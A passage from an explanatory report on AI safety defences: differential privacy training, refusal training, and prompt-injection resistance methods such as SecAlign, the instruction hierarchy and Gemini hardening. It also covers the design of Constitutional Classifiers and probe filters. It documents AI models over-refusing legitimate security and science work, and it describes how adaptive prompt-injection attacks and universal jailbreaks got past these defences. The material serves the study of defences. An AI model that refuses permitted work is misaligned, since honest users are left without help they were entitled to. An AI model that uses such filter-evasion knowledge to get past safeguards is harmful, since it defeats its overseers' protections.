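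Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, after studying the model the attacker can be at most 73% sure that it was if ε is 1, and 88% sure if ε is 2. If ε is 8, the maximum is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit. Real attackers may learn much less than these limits allow.

### How private training works

The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, which is the usual way to train a neural network. It repeats these steps:

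1. The training program picks a random batch of examples. For each one, it calculates a gradient, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the error on that example.
2. It clips the gradients by scaling down any that are longer than a fixed limit C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total and uses the result to update the weights.
4. It keeps an account of the privacy spent on all the updates so far.

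In symbols, the averaged gradient is

(1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ],

where B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The standard deviation of the noise is C times a number called the noise multiplier. Clipping limits the influence of each example, and the noise hides what influence remains. Because the weights end up different, DP-SGD is an integrated defence.

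The noise in the total does not depend on the batch size, so it matters less when batches are very large. Google used this approach for VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Training used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and took 100,000 updates, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the dataset.

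### The accuracy lost by language models

VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size with a newer design, and GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
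| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma scored 3 to 29 points lower than Gemma 3. Private training may not account for the whole difference, because VaultGemma uses the architecture and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

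Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the model produced the next 50. Google found no memorisation, even when counting near-copies, whereas every other Gemma model had memorised some text.

Developers can instead apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning an existing model. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* with GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then asked it to write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

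| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model 4 to 5 points more accurate, and differential privacy removed most or all of that gain. The drop compared with ordinary fine-tuning was statistically significant in every case except the AI articles at an ε of 16. These scores came from an automated checker that often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but the judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

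Perplexity, a common measure of language models, measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower value is better. On the science articles, the private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims, so a developer who checked only perplexity could miss the loss.

### Why rare cases lose most

If removing a record from the training data would leave a model nearly the same, the model cannot learn much that only that record contains. Suppose a fact appears in one training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would output it 1% of the time. If ε is 2, a model trained with the sequence can output the fact at most about 7.4% of the time. This limit applies equally to private facts, such as a patient's address, and useful ones, such as the only description of a rare side effect.

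VaultGemma's settings allow a rough estimate of how often a pattern must occur in the training data for the model to learn it. Each sequence entered about four batches on average, so it could push the weights in its own direction by at most about 4C. Over 100,000 updates, the noise in that direction would typically add up to 0.614 × √100,000 × C, or about 194C. By this estimate, about 50 sequences would have to push in the same direction to match the noise. A pattern found in one sequence in a thousand would appear in about 13 million sequences and would easily outweigh the noise. The estimate ignores how gradients change during training.

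Ramesh and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared in the training data, and found that a private model learned it only if it appeared several times. With stricter privacy, the model did not learn the facts even at the highest frequencies they tested. It produced false claims rather than leaving out what it had not learned. They found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely.

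Accuracy should also fall more for small groups of people, for the same reason. If only a few patients in a hospital's data have an unusual form of a disease, their combined records have little influence on the model compared with the noise. Clipping probably makes this worse. A model tends to learn the common cases first, so the unusual ones keep producing large gradients, which the program then shrinks. Ramesh and colleagues tested rare facts rather than groups of people, so their figures do not measure this loss.

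### What the guarantees leave out

Randomised smoothing gives no guarantee against changes larger than the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that the votes alone are not enough to certify a larger radius, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same votes would give a different answer. A particular classifier may still resist larger changes, but only tests can show that.

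Many realistic changes are far outside the radius. If a sticker covers 1,000 pixels and alters each of their three colour values by 100 levels, the change measures about 21, while the largest radius in the ImageNet table is 2. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also be a large change by this measure, although a person would hardly notice it.

Differential privacy protects single records, so its guarantee weakens when a secret appears in several of them. The guarantee limits how many times more likely an output can become because of the secret, and with k records this limit rises from e^ε to about e^(kε). Suppose a model that had never seen a certain six-digit code would produce it one time in a million. With an ε of 2, a model that had seen the code in one record could produce it at most about 7 times in a million. If the code were in six records, the limit would be about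 16%, and with seven it would exceed 100% and so rule nothing out.

This matters for VaultGemma because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. Google states that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google also split long documents into several sequences, so one person's medical history could count as many records. The memorisation test suggests that VaultGemma leaks much less than the guarantee would allow in such cases, but it does not prove this.

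Differential privacy has the same weakness against poisoning. It limits the effect of one poisoned document, but at an ε of 2 it gives no useful guarantee against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

Differential privacy also covers only the training in which the developer used it. If a developer adds it only during fine-tuning, the model can still reveal whatever it memorised earlier. To protect a person instead of a sequence, the developer would have to treat everything about that person as one record, which is hard with web text because it often does not show whom it is about.

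## Training language models to refuse misuse and ignore injected instructions

No certificate covers a request for a scam letter or an instruction hidden in an email, because nobody can list every wording that would count as an attack. Developers instead train language models on examples of attacks and then test them. A trained model may still help an attacker, or it may refuse honest users and ignore instructions it should follow.

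### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Refusal training comes later and usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional aim as teaching the model either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it.

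The model must learn from the examples what makes a request harmful. Harmful requests tend to share words and subjects, which are easier to learn than the intentions behind the requests. *XSTest* (2023) attributes needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to certain words. One version of Llama 2 called questions such as how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and did not answer them, but another version answered readily.

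*OR-Bench* (2024), another test of over-refusal, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It generates its prompts automatically, which makes a much larger test possible. Tests also need harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on harmless ones alone. XSTest therefore includes harmful prompts, many worded similarly to the harmless ones.

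The leading models now refuse few harmless requests on their developers' own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, reports that it refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The refusals were mostly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so people who work on those subjects would be refused far more often than the average suggests. Anthropic says the newer Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These figures cover only refusals by the model itself, and a separate filter may still block a request that the model would have answered.

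Independent tests can give different results. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models on biology laboratory procedures. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 requests, or 7.1%, while eight other models, including Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, refused none. Each refusal scored zero, which lowered Gemini's result. The figures do not show whether Gemini also refused more of the requests that a model should refuse.

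### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Security work is a difficult case because defenders and attackers discuss the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024.

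| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Containing an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Containing no such word | 11.2% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Students' requests were 2.72 times as likely to be refused if they contained one of the eleven words on the researchers' list. The requests without these words were the students' other requests, not the same requests in milder words, although Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent". Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks themselves.

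The words also account for few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained one, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals were of requests with none of the words. A predictor that used only attack words and claims of authorisation ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor that used a numerical summary of the whole request did so 83% of the time. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests. Scale's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), attributes the refusals to "surface-level lexical cues", which is a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports.

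Models refused students more often when they said they were authorised (21.8% compared with 11.6%), possibly because attackers make the same claim. When the team rewrote refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a model sometimes answers a request that it refused the first time, and the study reports no test in which the team sent the refused requests again unchanged. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, appears to be based on about ten requests.

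The refusal count is probably too high. A program counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. When three of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions, they found 70 refusals where it had counted 100. The rate at which they agreed with the program implies that 35 of its 100 were not refusals and that it had missed 5. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might contain, so the figures for some tasks could be more inflated than others. Campbell and colleagues also do not give the number of requests for each task, so the 43.8% for system hardening could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

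All the requests came from defenders, so the study cannot show how many refusals a developer could remove without helping attackers. One student asked for a program to test a network for default passwords, and an attacker might send the same request. The study is good evidence that these three models sometimes failed people doing legitimate work, but it provides little evidence about the models of 2026. The trade-off between refusing attackers and helping defenders remains, though. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses legitimate ones more often.

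### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues give an example of a yes-or-no decision about a request going wrong. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for details on setting off a firework compound from a distance, once in neutral wording and once in more suspicious wording. The model answered the first version in full and refused the second, although both asked for the same information.

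Their alternative, *safe completion*, scores what the model writes. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative. These invented scores show how the formula works for a question with a dangerous side:

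| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the rules | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A bare refusal now gets very little reward, so training encourages the model to offer something safe instead. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the two scores, which is that a minor violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful.

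OpenAI also changed its policy, which had required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model may give general information unless the answer would make harm materially easier, but it should still refuse a user who states a harmful intention.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones. It also scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than one point higher on malicious ones, on a four-point scale. Part of that large difference comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal always scores 1 and a refusal with safety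 advice scores 2.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 did better than o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

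The remaining failures also seem less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, safe completion did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. None of these tests used adaptive attacks, so they show a better experience for ordinary users but not how well the model resists someone determined to misuse it.

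Other developers try to improve the refusal itself without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Teaching a model which text to obey

In a prompt injection attack, the user's request is legitimate, so the model should carry it out rather than refuse. It has to ignore the injected instruction because of where it came from, even if the same instruction would be harmless coming from the user.

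StruQ, an early defence of this kind, gives the model separate channels for instructions and data. The software around the model puts the user's request in one channel and any retrieved email or web page in the other. It also has to prevent the model from mistaking text in the data channel for the start of an instruction. Developers then train the model to treat the channels differently, because marking the text is not enough by itself.

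*SecAlign* (2024) does this with pairs of good and bad answers. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data consist of the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is about yoga. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β[M(good) − M(bad)]),

where M is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began, β is a fixed setting, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer gains on the bad one. Because M compares the model with its original version, the loss also discourages changes that do nothing to separate the two answers.

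SecAlign's developers had reported almost no loss of benign utility. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on larger models and on agents, and found a severe loss. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%, but its benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

The cause was that SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When an agent starts work, the last instruction is usually the user's request, and the model often gave no response. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data. They also replaced the training answers, which an outdated model had written, with answers from the undefended version of the model they were training. For Llama-3.3-70B, neither change was enough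 on its own.

The table gives results on AgentDojo, where the attacks were fixed in advance.

| Model | Training | Benign utility before | Benign utility after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign | 59.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign | 59.8% | 84.5% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Meta-SecAlign | 43.3% | 42.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
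| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 89.7% | 87.6% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta-SecAlign | 56.7% | 54.6% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

SecAlign's perfect security in the first row means little, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. The rise to 84.5% in the second row is atypical. The undefended Llama model often failed to use its tools or got stuck in a loop, and the new training fixed this for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not establish. The last three rows give a better idea of the usual loss in performance. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so each of these models completed only one or two fewer with the defence, which could be chance.

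A model that learns to ignore instructions in data might also struggle with legitimate text that contains instructions, such as a manual. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to reword commands without carrying them out. The trained Llama model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended one, so the training helped on this test.

The other drawbacks are small. Training Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign took seven hours on eight high-end processors, and the defence adds no computation when the model runs. An operator can also trade some security for utility without retraining, by scaling the change to the weights up or down.

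Security was much weaker against an adaptive attacker with full access to the weights. In a test on simpler tasks, such an attacker succeeded 47.1% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. This level of access is realistic here because anyone can download the model's weights, but an attacker would usually have to steal the weights of a model behind a commercial interface.

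OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, in an order called the *instruction hierarchy*. System instructions come first, followed by those from the developer who built the application, the user and finally the tools. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can learn to over-refuse as a shortcut, since refusing avoids the conflict. They trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts designed to prevent such shortcuts, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and they report "minimal capability regression".

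### Hardening Gemini

Google DeepMind applied this kind of training to a commercial model, Gemini 2.5, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The team wrote a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools, and ran automated attacks to find injected text that worked. For each successful attack, they generated a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. They then trained the model on these responses and added reinforcement learning. They included an email tool in the training data but left out a calendar tool, to check whether the defence carried over to a tool the model had not been trained on.

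In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the model send out the user's passport number.

| Attacks | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, email tool | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, calendar tool | 100% | 94.6% |
| Average of three adaptive attacks on both tools | 89% | 42% |

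The first row comes from a larger set of tools and private data. An attacker who prepared the attack on Gemini 2.5 itself nearly always succeeded with the calendar tool, using only 2,160 queries, so the first row alone understates the remaining risk. These tests covered the model without the other protections in Google's products. When the team added a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information, the strongest calendar attack succeeded 6.2% of the time. However, the warning can get in the way, since users sometimes want an assistant to share their details with someone they trust.

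Shi and colleagues say that training on attacks did not noticeably harm Gemini's other abilities, and they present this as a counterexample to the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described for images. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, which put it level with other top models. The finished model was therefore competitive, but to tell whether the training harmed it, they would have to compare it with the same model trained without the attacks. Votes on chatbot answers could also fail to reveal worse performance on agent tasks, as the knowledge tests did for SecAlign. Even so, the claim may well be true, and Chen and colleagues found only small losses with a similar approach.

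### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. Developers can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns the material. This integrated defence is most useful for models with public weights, because their developers cannot rely on filters or accounts.

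*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach with material relevant to biological weapons. Models trained without the material were much harder to retrain for harmful use than models with safeguards added later, and they showed no loss in tests of unrelated abilities.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is more likely to weaken a model's abilities in related subjects than in unrelated ones. Much of what a vaccine researcher needs to know overlaps with what a filter for biological threats is designed to remove. If a model refuses a question by mistake, the user can rephrase it or explain its purpose, but neither will help if the model never learned the answer. Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct, since the developer has to train the model again on the missing documents.

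Filtering works only where the harm depends on specialised knowledge. It would not stop a model from writing a scam letter, because that takes the same skills as writing any persuasive letter. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may be able to look up what its developer filtered out.

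## Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and use an operational defence, a filter that screens the text going in and coming out.

### The parts of a filter

A filter takes some text, gives it a score, compares the score with a threshold and acts if the score is higher.

An input filter checks the user's request and can block it before the model starts work, but it can't take the answer into account. An output filter checks the model's answer, but may miss what the answer means without the request. An exchange filter checks both together. If it runs while the model is writing, the user doesn't have to wait for a check on the finished answer, but the answer may break off partway through.

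The score usually comes from a classifier, often a small language model trained on harmful and harmless examples. How to respond to a high score is a separate decision.

| Action on a flag | Effect on an honest user | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | Gets no answer and has to rephrase | Learns that the request scored too high |
| Warn and ask for confirmation | Loses a few seconds | Can confirm and carry on |
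| Send the request to a weaker model | Gets a poorer answer | Gets only what the weaker model can provide |
| Hold the request for a person to review | Waits, and a stranger reads the text | Waits, and may attract attention |
| Change the answer without saying so | Gets a poorer answer and doesn't know why | Learns little about the filter |

Review can also reduce users' privacy, because the operator has to keep their text. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said it would keep business customers' traffic with the model for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms.

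### Moving the threshold

Suppose a filter's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless requests and one centred on 4 for attacks, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so any threshold will block some harmless requests and let some attacks through.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30.9% | 0.023% | 233 |
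| 3 | 15.9% | 0.135% | 1,350 |
| 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.62% | 6,210 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 22,750 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 more than halves the missed attacks but blocks more than four times as many harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, the extra wrongful blocks far outnumber the extra attacks caught. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, the lower threshold catches about 9 more attacks and blocks about 4,860 more harmless requests. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least 530 times as much harm as a wrongful block. To justify lowering the threshold again, from 2.5 to 2, a missed attack would have to do about 3,750 times as much harm.

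Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a better classifier. If a better classifier centred the scores for attacks on 5, a threshold of 3 would miss 2.3% of attacks instead of 15.9% and block no more harmless requests than before.

Developers can also set how often a filter blocks users, then measure how much security it provides. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared several of Anthropic's filters after setting each to block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT.

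Anthropic deliberately sets a low threshold for blocking requests where a missed attack could be disastrous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless. The margin also limits the harm from a partial bypass, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter mostly gains access to these requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

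Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on them.

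The 2025 version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more computation. In a public challenge with prizes, testers still found one *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on most questions about a subject.

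Later testing found attacks that neither classifier recognised, because the harm was clear only from the request and the answer together. These attacks made the model perform worse, which is a drawback for the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with one exchange classifier. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair, because a larger classifier now had to process the answers as well as the requests.

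### Two stages instead of one

Most requests are plainly harmless, so running the expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a *cascade*, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + r·c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and r is the share of exchanges that the cheap one passes on. In the table, c₂ is 1. The second and third rows use approximate figures from Cunningham and colleagues, and the last is an invented example.

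| First stage | c₁ | r | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Small classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe on the model's activations | almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |
| Probe with a lower threshold | almost 0 | 20% | 0.20 |

With the small classifier, the first stage uses 77% of the compute, so passing on fewer exchanges would save little. Replacing the small classifier with a probe cuts the cascade's compute by a factor of about eight, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. An operator with a probe could pass on one exchange in five and still use less than half as much compute as with the small classifier (last row).

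The cascade with a small first stage cut computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but cascading explains only part of that reduction. An updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3.

Using two stages also changes the error rates. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so if the first flags 95% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade stops only about 90%. The system blocks fewer harmless exchanges, because both stages have to flag an exchange wrongly. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05%. Since a false alarm in the first stage doesn't by itself block anyone, that stage's threshold can be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of the attacks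 in their own test collection.

### The probe

The probe is one of the activation detectors from the first section. For each token t, it calculates

z_t = w·a_t + b,

where a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights with one for each activation, and b is a constant. A higher z_t means the text looks more harmful.

The probe reads activations that the model has to calculate anyway, so it adds very little work. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's public models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

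One flag ends the answer, so a single odd word should not be enough to cause it. During training, the probe's scores are therefore averages over 16 tokens. There is another difficulty, which is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token in that answer as harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The training loss instead gives the errors at token t the weight

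exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s),

where z̄_t is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange. Most of the weight falls where the probe is most confident of harm. Harmless openings then count for very little, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation brings a large penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe, almost as few as got past a separate classifier built on the Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The probe did flag more harmless scientific requests. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so a combination worked better than either alone. In the final system, the score for an escalated exchange is

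0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

### How good are the reported results?

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested four designs with paid outside testers. They counted an attack as high-risk if, for more than five of eight dangerous questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
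|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe (2026 system) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the most convincing result. Anthropic says the 2026 system adds roughly 1% to the computing used by Claude Opus 4, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing.

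The 0.38% refusal figure for the 2025 version is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate on production traffic, while Anthropic announced it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. An increase makes more sense as a measure of the filter's effect, because the model already refuses some requests without the filter. The figure would then mean 0.38 percentage points, or about four extra refusals per 1,000 requests.

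In a month of shadow testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 2026 system flagged 0.05% of requests but blocked none. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of requests. Compared with that, the drop is about a third. The 2026 system also flagged slightly more than the two designs in between, although the figures come from different periods. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it is an upper limit on the share of requests flagged by mistake. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, up to 5,000 would be flagged by mistake each day.

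The evidence that security improved is weaker than it appears in the table. Testers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. At the rate for the cascade with a small classifier, they would have found about 1.7, so the result does not show that the probe made the system safer. At the 2025 design's rate they would have found 3.7, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions between rounds of testing.

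Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the 2026 system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Nobody found one for the cascade with a small classifier during its prize programme either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. The 2026 result therefore suggests that such an attack is hard to find, but does not show that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the software around a filter could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers themselves were sound.

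### Filtering by subject

OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first checks the subject of an exchange instead of looking for an attack. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides whether the exchange concerns a dangerous field such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

This probably makes the first decision easier, since a question about a virus is recognisable as biology whatever the user intends. But r in the cost formula then includes biology questions from every student and doctor, so the operator pays to check many more plainly innocent requests. These users still get their answers as long as the second stage clears their requests. Cunningham and colleagues give no refusal or cost figures for OpenAI's system, so it is impossible to say which approach is better value.

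SafeProbing, like Anthropic's probe, works from inside the model. In the survey by Mia and colleagues, it raised over-refusal with one model but not the other. A low false alarm rate on Claude may therefore not carry over to another developer's model.

### Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic applied a far stricter filter in June 2026, when it released the same model under two names. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and everyone else got Fable 5. If Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions ran without falling back to the older model, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

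Complaints began within a day. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted the security researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded, and he thought the filter was reacting to keywords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CSO, a trade publication, that his routine incident-response and forensic work went to Opus 4.8.

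These are individual experiences, and Suiche could only guess at how the filter worked. But Anthropic agrees that the filter should allow such work. It later listed secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it as benign, and said that any blocks of such work were probably false positives caused by the safety margin. The cybersecurity classifiers are, however, meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Anthropic says this differs from a real attack in who is doing it and with what permission, which cannot be established from the text of a request.

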